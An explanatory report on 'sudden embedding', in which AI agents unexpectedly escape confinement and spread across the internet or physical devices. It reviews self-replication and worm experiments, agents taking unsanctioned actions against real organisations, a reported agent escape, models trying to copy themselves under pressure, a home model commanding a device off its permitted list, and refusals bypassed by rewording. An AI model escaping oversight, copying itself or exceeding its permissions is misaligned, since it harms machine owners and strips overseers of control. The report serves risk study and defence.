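# Sudden embedding of AI agents in the internet or the physical world: how it could happen, why surprise makes it more dangerous, and what could reduce the risk

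## The scenario and its terms

Sudden embedding is a risk scenario in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In this scenario, an AI system that its developers had confined or thought harmless quickly becomes an active and lasting part of the internet or the physical world, sooner than the people responsible for it expect. Writers have discussed parts of the idea since at least 1960, mostly under other names.

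In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new AI system by having it repair a large piece of software on a computer with no approved internet connection. On a Friday evening, the system comes across a way to reach machines outside the test and uses them because more computing power helps with the repair. It also starts copies of itself there so that the work continues if one copy stops. A monitoring tool sends an alert, but the engineer on call reads it an hour later, takes it for a misconfigured test and does not investigate. By Monday, when someone works out what happened, copies are running on other people's machines in several countries, and a few have opened accounts and are corresponding with strangers. Switching off the original computer does not stop any of these copies.

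The company thought it knew the worst its test could do. Over one weekend, the test spread into a setting where nobody could list the possible outcomes, before anyone who could stop it understood what was happening. Nobody planned this, and the system did not have to be hostile or brilliant for it to happen.

### Agents, domains and embedding

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a program that looks up trains, buys a ticket and rebooks when the train is late is an agent, but a program that only answers questions about train times is not.

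A *closed domain* is a bounded setting whose possible effects people know in advance. Software companies build such settings for testing. OpenAI, for example, uses sandboxes, test environments that limit which programs a model can execute and keep its actions from affecting anything outside the test. An older example is tic-tac-toe, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Each player can consider every possibility, so a complete theory of the game exists. Chess, checkers, war and business competition have no such theory in practice.

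Chess and war also differ in how far their effects reach, which matters more for this scenario. Wiener described checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves, but the worst result was a lost game, because nothing the program did could affect anything beyond the board. A domain can be closed in its effects even when the behaviour inside it is unpredictable. Developers rely on this whenever they test a system they do not fully understand, so they also rely on the boundary being where they think it is.

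An *open domain* is a domain too large to list or model in full. The main ones are the internet and the physical world, which are also hard to switch off. Critch and Krueger (2020) observed in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the owners of most present-day machines could safely shut them down or destroy them, but that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner.

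A system is *embedded* when it can act within an open domain, persist there, and both change the domain and be changed by it. An agent with its own accounts, a memory, and customers who depend on it is embedded in the internet, while one that reads three web pages and then stops is not. The operators of an embedded agent usually wanted it to be embedded, so embedding alone is no sign that anything has gone wrong. The scenario also requires the embedding to be *abrupt*, meaning fast compared with the time people need to notice and respond, and a *surprise*, meaning that the people responsible did not expect or did not recognise it.

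### Capability, embedding and expectation

People who talk about "fast AI" may mean that AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, that they are spreading into the world quickly, or that events are surprising everyone. One of these can happen without the others, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes much confusion.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates the speed of capability growth from its smoothness. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% economic growth to arrive years before AI powerful enough for 100%. If that gap turned out to be much shorter, progress would still be continuous as long as capability rose without sudden jumps, but people might have little more time to react than if it had jumped.

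A system's behavior can also change fairly sharply even when its general ability grows smoothly. According to *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a model's knowledge may increase gradually while a particular skill, such as persuasion or automated research, quickly goes from working some of the time to working reliably. A somewhat lower failure rate can turn an agent that fails halfway through most long tasks into one that completes many of them.

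How fast systems become embedded is a separate question, and the best-known evidence suggests it happens slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly simple regressions with a few hand-picked inputs, even though better methods have long been available. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan broadly agrees with a summary of one cause: products such as self-driving cars have to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them, which takes time, and people may be reluctant to be guinea pigs.

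This is good evidence about the planned route, in which a court or a hospital decides to adopt a system, but it says much less about the unplanned one. The agent in the invented case became embedded without going through procurement, so the friction that slows adoption in safety-critical work did not slow it.

The speed of a change is separate from whether anyone expects it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. That change would be abrupt but expected, since it has been publicly forecast. In Wiener's example of a slow but unnoticed change, the owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximise production goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have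 stopped six months earlier. Any accountant who looked during those months could have acted. The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which prices collapsed within minutes, was both abrupt and unexpected. Critch and Krueger trace it to the trading algorithms of competing firms, which interacted in a way that none of the firms had intended.

A forecast also has to reach the right person. One that circulates only among researchers does not help an engineer who sees an odd log entry and has no reason to connect it to the forecast. People can be surprised even after a direct warning. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got out of a security test and onto the internet in July 2026. Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

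### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

Much of the older debate about speed used the phrase "hard takeoff", often without making clear what it meant. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, split the phrase into two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

*Sudden emergence* is the hypothesis that AI development will produce mostly inconsequential systems and then suddenly jump to extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity *to* AGI. *Explosive aftermath* is the hypothesis that once the first highly capable system exists, later systems will improve extremely rapidly until they reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes this as a discontinuity *from* AGI.

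Either could be true without the other. AGI might arrive through years of small steps and then improve very quickly, or it might arrive in one leap and then stall for lack of computer chips. The two also rest on different arguments, and the debate over an explosive aftermath doesn't depend on how AGI first arrived. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the usual case for one, a feedback loop in which systems that can automate AI research build better systems, which do the research better still. Sceptics reply that the loop must wait for new chips, which are slow to make. Forethought answers that better software might raise performance a great deal on existing chips.

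The natural test for sudden emergence is how often technologies jump at all. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it delivers at once. If a machine's top speed had been rising by 5 km/h a year and a new model added 50 km/h, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Jumps larger than about ten years are rare on the measures people care about. AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that AGI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, likewise expected fairly continuous progress. *Foom & Doom 1* still defends something close to the old picture of a sudden jump, while conceding that the vast majority of safety researchers rate it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

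Sudden embedding does not require either of Garfinkel's hypotheses to be true. A system of ordinary ability that has been around for months could gain a connection or permissions it lacked before, and spread. Conversely, a laboratory could make an enormous leap in capability and keep the result on a locked machine, so that nothing becomes embedded. AI Impacts hints at this difference in its list of worrying events. It says that a single group gaining a decisive advantage and a single all-important deployment arguably require a large discontinuity, but it attaches no such condition to "other very sudden and surprising events". Evidence that AI progress is smooth is therefore evidence against only one route to sudden embedding. If either hypothesis were true, the system that spread would be far more capable, and the stakes would be correspondingly higher.

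### Wiener's warning

The worry about human reaction time is much older than debates about AGI. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued against the assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they made it.

His argument starts from the premise that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to finish. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful, just as good brakes don't help a driver who notices a wall too late.

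Wiener added that people exercise control through feedback. They act, see the result and adjust, which takes information as well as strength. He compared losing that information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can no longer sense the body's position from them, and so cannot stand. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch but no timely information about events may not know when to use it until it is too late. Wiener saw the danger in action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over.

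The word "irrevocable" matters there because a slow response wastes time and money if people can undo what a machine has done, but if they cannot, the first few minutes may determine the outcome. The bottle factory also shows that "fast" is relative, since six months was too fast for an owner who checked the stock once a year.

Wiener concluded that people who use such machines should be quite sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want. He did not propose a faster way to raise the alarm. His examples, which include the factory and the enchanted broom of the sorcerer's apprentice, stay in a known location, and somebody knows, or could look up, how to stop them. The modern scenario has the same mismatch of time scales, but its agents also persist and spread. In the invented case at the start, the engineers would have had to find the copies before they could stop them.

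### Prepotence, release and conversion

At the far end of the scenario lies a condition that Critch and Krueger named *prepotence*. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two tests:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
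- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

The second test is perhaps stricter than practical safety needs, because real governments and companies rarely agree unanimously on anything. If humanity could stop a system by shutting down a large share of the world's data centres but could not agree to do so, the system would keep running even though it would not count as prepotent.

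The first test is also strict, but neither test mentions intelligence. Critch and Krueger chose the definition partly to avoid depending on superintelligence. They list three abilities that might each be enough: scientific and engineering skill beyond the combined efforts of the world's human experts, the social skill to get nations to cede control of their resources, and the ability to replicate quickly. The third is closest to sudden embedding, because a system might copy itself and consume resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. A virus that gets past the immune system can similarly destroy a large animal without being cleverer than the animal. Critch and Krueger use "system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so a scattered population of agents could be prepotent.

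Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* if deploying it would create conditions that the human species could not survive. A prepotent system need not be misaligned, but they think it probably will be unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, because humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, and most large changes to the Earth would push conditions outside that range.

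Critch and Krueger divide involuntary deployments, in which such a system ends up at large against its developers' wishes, into two kinds. One is a *release*, in which a system that is already dangerous gets out. The developers may let it out by mistake, just as someone can be responsible for a nuclear meltdown that no one intended. Outsiders may steal it by hacking or by force, or a running copy may develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it.

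In a *conversion*, a system becomes dangerous after being deployed with everyone's approval. Uncontrolled interactions may change it. Critch and Krueger describe a related case, which they classify as poor coordination between developers. One group deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the deployed system finds and uses it. A conversion can also happen without any change to the system. If a war destroys the resources or cooperation that people relied on to keep the system in check, they can no longer control it.

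Critch and Krueger defined both terms for systems that threaten human survival, but the distinction works just as well for less dangerous ones. The invented case is a release. An example of a conversion would be a booking assistant, already used by ten thousand firms, that gains an unforeseen ability when another company updates its service. A better-sealed test computer would not help with the booking assistant, because the ability did not exist when the assistant was tested.

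"Involuntary" also differs in meaning from "surprising". Critch and Krueger's examples of involuntary deployment assume developers who know or suspect that they have something dangerous and lose control of it anyway. They use "unrecognised prepotence" for cases where the developers never realised how powerful the system was or would become. A surprise embedding can follow either pattern.

Most versions of the scenario fall well short of prepotence. In the mildest, an agent reaches one website it had no permission to use, does a little damage and loses access the same day. In more serious versions, copies survive for weeks on machines whose owners have not noticed them, or a population of agents becomes so entangled with ordinary services that removing it means breaking things people need. Incidents of the mildest kind have been documented, but prepotence is supported only by argument, and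 Critch and Krueger themselves wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten human survival.

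## What makes an AI system part of the internet or the physical world

Five things matter most in making an AI system part of the internet or the physical world: ways to act, memory that outlasts one task, resources (computing power, credentials and money), the ability to run more copies, and people who depend on the system. An agent that loses its access to a website within a day may run the same underlying model as a population of copies that survives for weeks on strangers' machines, but the two differ in these things. A system can have some of them without the rest. For example, thousands of people may rely on a customer-service agent that cannot copy itself, and a self-copying program can run on a neglected TV box without anyone relying on it.

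### Inside and outside the game

All five would be much less worrying in a closed domain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what changes in an open one by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything around her.

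Much of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. It drops the environments that don't fit what it has observed, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine could do this, because the calculation is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and exchange only fixed kinds of signal with it.

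A sealed test treats an AI agent as if it were Alexei. The testers decide what the agent can see and do, and they know what the environment contains. On the internet the agent is in Emmy's position, which undermines the test. Neither the agent nor its developers can model the internet fully, because it is much larger than they are, so the developers can't list the situations that their test missed. The agent also consists partly of files on a computer, including the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), its instructions, its saved notes, and the *harness* (the software that connects the model to its tools). Anyone who controls the computer can edit these files, and that may include the agent.

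The agent's channels aren't fixed either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large enough environment may contain other copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where its inputs and outputs begin. An agent that opens an email account also gains a channel it didn't have during its safety test, so its own action has changed the conditions under which the test result held.

"Embedded" has a broader meaning for Demski and Garrabrant than it does in the sudden-embedding scenario. They count every physical agent as embedded, even a program on a sealed test computer, because it runs on a physical chip. The scenario is about how much of an open domain a system can reach and how long it lasts there. Both are matters of degree, and the five components are a way to measure them.

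### The five components

Operators supply most of an agent's *ways to act*. They give it a browser, a mailbox or a payment card, as ordinary subscribers to personal agents now do. One can measure this component by listing the outside systems the agent can change, or by testing how demanding a task it can finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the second approach. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a set level of reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

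An agent can do more with its permissions than a list of them suggests. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with the open internet available. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that one permission made many different actions possible.

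*Memory* usually sits outside the model, because the model's weights normally stay fixed after training. An operator may provide a database, or the agent may write notes anywhere it can save a file. The simplest way to measure the effect of memory is to compare how well the agent does with and without the notes. Anthropic ran a version of this test on small models that had to get an AI model working on an unfamiliar device. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time, while later generations, which could read notes left by earlier copies, reached as much as 84%. Because all of that improvement was in the notes, removing it would require finding the file, not just restarting the model.

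*Resources* start with the operator's budget, though an agent might also earn money, buy computing time or take over machines. A useful measure is the cost of running one copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for hardware that can run a capable 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or very roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. (Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) A business with a few customers could cover that. If a copy runs on a hijacked machine, the machine's owner pays for it.

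The hardware can be much cheaper if speed doesn't matter. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with off-brand household devices. In one, a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed a 300-token answer takes about 13 minutes. That is too slow for a conversation, but it matters less for a program with no one waiting for it.

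The *ability to run more copies* depends first on access to the model's weights. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download them. An agent that runs on a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, would have to steal them or settle for installing another model. Settling for another model is becoming less of a handicap as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The measures for this component are the success rate per attempt, the doubling time, and the reproduction number R, which is the average number of new copies each copy creates before somebody removes it.

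*Dependence* is the component that only other people can supply, usually by gradually handing over work and losing the habit of doing it themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reported over 90% for September in a securities filing. Dependence can also be emotional. CMS, a law firm, cites an AISI finding that 33% of UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. These figures measure use, which is weaker than dependence. Measuring dependence properly would require switching the system off and recording what stopped working and for how long.

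### Whether models can copy themselves

Researchers have tested copying more closely than the other four components. AISI's RepliBench (2025) divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run there, and keeping access to it. Its 20 groups of tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

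AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 tasks, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later stages, especially staying on a machine once they had reached it.

RepliBench scores each stage separately, which makes models look more capable of completing the whole process than they are. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI judged that models of late 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside controlled settings.

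Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, tested the stages together in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with its harness and instructions. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

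| Model | Weights | Runs with a working copy | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% | 42 of 127 |
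| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 of 59 |

The Claude models rarely failed at the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but failed to get a copy running in 34 of them. It lacked skills closer to ordinary systems administration, such as moving very large files and getting software to start, and the two later versions of Claude were progressively better at these. This is a reason to expect that general progress in AI will raise self-copying ability even if nobody trains for it. Refusals also matter. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 15% of runs, counting those in which it refused, but Air and colleagues found that rewording the request often got around a refusal by the Qwen models.

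Copies could sometimes make further copies. When the researchers started Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it succeeded in 9% of runs, and in 6% at the next step. They also started the smaller Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it moved through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. That single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

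The targets were easy to attack because each had one simple flaw, had no defensive software, and stored login details where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had the powerful processors a copy needs. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. Experts told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also create a lot of suspicious traffic.

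In a test on a more realistic network, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from Toronto and Cambridge built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around a small open-weight model (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and smart devices with common weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies.

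The worm could run on weak devices because copies there sent their questions to a model on a stronger machine that the worm had already taken over. This partly answers the objection about hardware. Defenders might concentrate on breaking this link, since a copy on a weak device can do little once it loses contact with every stronger machine. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have hidden the worm, so a malicious version could be harder to notice. But they also planted the weaknesses themselves, and their custom harness gave the model a lot of technical knowledge it lacked.

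In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI models could get AI running on the cheapest hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of device. In a separate test, the much larger GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in 4 of 5 trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think a self-copying system built on one would double in days.

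Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers' own software launched the programs, told them to spread and left the devices without a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts and called their result an upper bound. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes their concession that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

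Kurtzer is right that no small model copied itself across household devices, but his criticism doesn't apply to the Palisade and Toronto experiments, in which copies ran on the machines they had taken over and went on to attack others. By late 2026, models could copy themselves between reasonably powerful, poorly defended machines. Small models could run on cheap machines but not yet spread across them without help. How long copies would last is much less clear. Air and colleagues stopped measuring once a copy answered, and although the Toronto worm ran for a week, it had a network to itself.

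In all these experiments, people told the models to spread. The evidence on whether models would do so unasked is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure, but also cite AISI, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The recorded attempts mostly follow a specific trigger, which is only partly reassuring because the trigger can be as ordinary as a job that would go faster on more machines.

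### From software to physical action

Software can act on the physical world about as quickly as it acts on the internet if a suitable machine is already built, powered and connected. Many machines already meet these conditions. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Most of them are poorly suited to anything except their current job. A welding arm, for example, can reach only what somebody puts in front of it.

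Vehicles are more mobile, and manufacturers can change their behavior remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance system and issued the remedy as a wireless software update. This makes repairs fast, but someone else who gained control of the update channel could make unwanted changes just as quickly.

Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power grids and water pumps, are an older precedent. In December 2015, human attackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, in part by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The recovery was quick because the grid still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. Dependence on a computer system can therefore come from how equipment is built as well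 as from people's habits.

In a small-scale example, Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. The command was harmless only because the light did not exist. This was one evening in one house, but it shows that a model can issue commands beyond its permissions without any attempt to escape.

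An AI agent can also act in the physical world through people. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, where human workers did the physical tasks. In a follow-up experiment, the company replaced the workers with a robot dog and compared how well people did with and without Claude's help. For an agent with money, hiring people is more flexible than using a robot, since a person can open a door, sign for a parcel or fix a broken machine. An agent can send a thousand job offers in a minute, but the people who accept still have to travel and sleep, and any of them may question the job or call the police.

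Automated laboratories face several of these limits at once. They can take instructions as text and run experiments overnight, but cells grow at their own pace and someone has to restock the chemicals. Building new hardware is slower still. Installing a copy of a model took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, but a new robot needs parts, a factory and electricity, and a new chip plant takes years to build. An agent that spreads through existing machines could therefore have physical effects early, long before it could expand or even maintain the hardware it runs on. Until robots can do that work, the agent would depend on people to replace failed parts and keep the power on, though those people might not know what they were maintaining.

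### Hossaini's argument about self-maintenance

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that an AI system that maintains itself could be dangerous long before it reaches the extreme intelligence that most warnings about AI catastrophe assume. In Hossaini's view, intelligence gives a system no motive to act. The independence that people fear is *agency* in a strong biological sense, the capacity to make self-interested decisions. So far only living things have shown this capacity, and they have it because they must capture energy, repair themselves and reproduce to go on existing.

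Evolution produced this kind of agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced thought. Hossaini describes a simple robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles with very limited vision and memory, partly because of how its body fitted its surroundings. If such a robot could also make its own replacements, it might spread as zebra mussels do and cause widespread harm without being intelligent.

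Ordinary computer worms support Hossaini to a point. WannaCry had no intelligence, yet in 2017 it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. It could act, ran on other people's computers, and copied itself, but nobody depended on it. Zebra mussels also persist without anyone depending on them, so dependence is evidently one way for a system to last but not a requirement.

Simple systems fall short on memory. WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, and patching the flaws they exploited was enough to interrupt its spread. Hossaini worries about computer viruses that mutate, which would be harder to predict. The nearest example so far is the Toronto worm, which worked out a new approach for each machine and exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. But it adapted through a language model's reasoning, so the persistence Hossaini fears depended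 on some of the intelligence he considers unnecessary. In the Palisade results, success rose from 6% to 81% across three versions of Claude, which also suggests that intelligence matters. The evidence so far suggests that a dangerous replicator would need far less intelligence than a superintelligence but much more than a slime mould.

Hossaini's definition requires a system to maintain itself for its own sake, and none of the tested systems did. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because a copy that passes on an instruction to keep spreading will behave much like one that spreads for its own sake.

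Hossaini focuses on energy, and so proposes engineering standards that stop machines from harvesting it directly from their environment, and audits of digital systems for unexplained consumption. The standards would do little against software replicators, which run on other people's computers that are already plugged in. Audits look more promising for large models, whose processors draw enough power for an attentive owner to notice, but few people would notice the slightly higher electricity bill from software running on a TV box.

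## How the change can come suddenly

Most of the factors that help embed an AI system in an open domain improve gradually. Models make slightly fewer mistakes, computing gets cheaper, and people connect their agents to one more service. These small changes can still add up to an abrupt change in effect. Agents can go from almost always failing a long task to usually finishing it, and copies that used to die out can start to multiply. Someone can add the one missing part to a nearly complete system. A company can also give millions of people access to an existing agent within weeks, without improving it.

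### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent must get every one right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing the task is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, even though the agent had gone from usually failing the whole task to usually finishing it.

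An agent with a small error rate *e* per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. The length is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step and about 69 at 99%.

Running many agents at once makes the change even sharper. If 1,000 agents each try the 50-step task once, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − (1 − *p*^50)^1000, where *p* is the reliability per step.

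| Reliability per step | Chance that one agent finishes | Chance that at least one of 1,000 finishes | Average number of the 1,000 that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.03% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | Almost 100% | 77 |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% | 605 |

An increase from 85% to 90% raises the chance that at least one agent succeeds from about 26% to over 99%. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a single agent at 90% still fails more than 99% of the time. A developer who ran it 100 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and could honestly report that the agent had never managed the task. If 1,000 customers then gave their agents the same task, at least one would almost certainly finish it.

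Reliability would rise from 85% to 90% in about three months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cybersecurity tasks, if the whole gain came from fewer errors per step.

The figures assume mistakes within a task are independent, which is doubtful. Agents can get stuck, and one early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. But they can also often notice a failed step and try again. If an agent that is 90% reliable on each step catches every mistake and gets one independent second try, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5% to 61%. A better harness might make this difference overnight, with no change to the model.

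The figures for 1,000 agents also assume that the agents fail independently. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and if the model can never do one of the steps, every copy will fail. In the extreme case where all the copies succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success at 90% reliability is 0.5%, the same as for a single agent. The 99.4% in the table is therefore close to a best case for the agents, unless somebody makes them try different approaches.

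If agents can communicate, one agent's success may help many others succeed. At 90% reliability per step, about five of the 1,000 agents finish. Suppose one of the five writes down what worked where the others can read it, and this raises every agent's reliability to 99% per step. About 600 would then finish on the next attempt. This is a realistic worry, since agents did share discoveries in July 2026. When agents share what they learn, the typical agent's success rate matters less than whether any agent succeeds and how quickly the others find out.

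### The threshold at R = 1

Self-copying has its own threshold, at a reproduction number (R) of 1. R is the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the average total, counting the first copy, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is 2 copies at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

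Above R = 1, the sum has no limit. Growth can continue until the copies run out of suitable machines, money or some other resource, or until people push R back below 1. Even at R = 1.1, the hundredth generation would average nearly 14,000 copies if nothing ran out.

R depends on how fast copies reproduce and how long they survive, so people can push it above the threshold of 1 without any change in the AI. A copy that creates one new copy every ten days and survives for nine days has an R of 0.9. If a hosting company's security team falls behind and the copy survives for eleven days, R becomes 1.1. A population that would have died out after about ten copies in total could now keep growing.

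Better models can have the same effect. As a rough illustration, suppose that each copy can attack four machines, as easy to break into as those in the Palisade experiments, before somebody removes it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in 19% of its runs, would have an R of about 0.8, and one copy would lead to four or five in total. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, which gives an R of about 1.3. Machines on the real internet are harder to find and break into, so the true values, which the experiments did not measure, are probably much lower.

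Luck also matters near the threshold. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, a population starting from one copy with R = 1.1 still dies out about 82% of the time. Three such outbreaks in a row would all die out more than half the time. Someone who had watched all three might reasonably conclude that these systems can't sustain themselves, but a fourth outbreak could still keep growing.

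Outbreaks get larger on average as R approaches 1 from below, which could be a warning sign. The sign is noisy, because even at R = 0.99 most outbreaks stay small and a few large ones account for most of the average. An observer would need to count many outbreaks, including those that nobody found interesting at the time.

### Overhang

An *overhang* is capability or resources that already exist but go unused until somebody supplies one missing piece. The Palisade results contain a small example. Anyone who looked only at Claude Opus 4's final score of 6% would have missed that it had already mastered the break-in and mainly lacked more routine skills.

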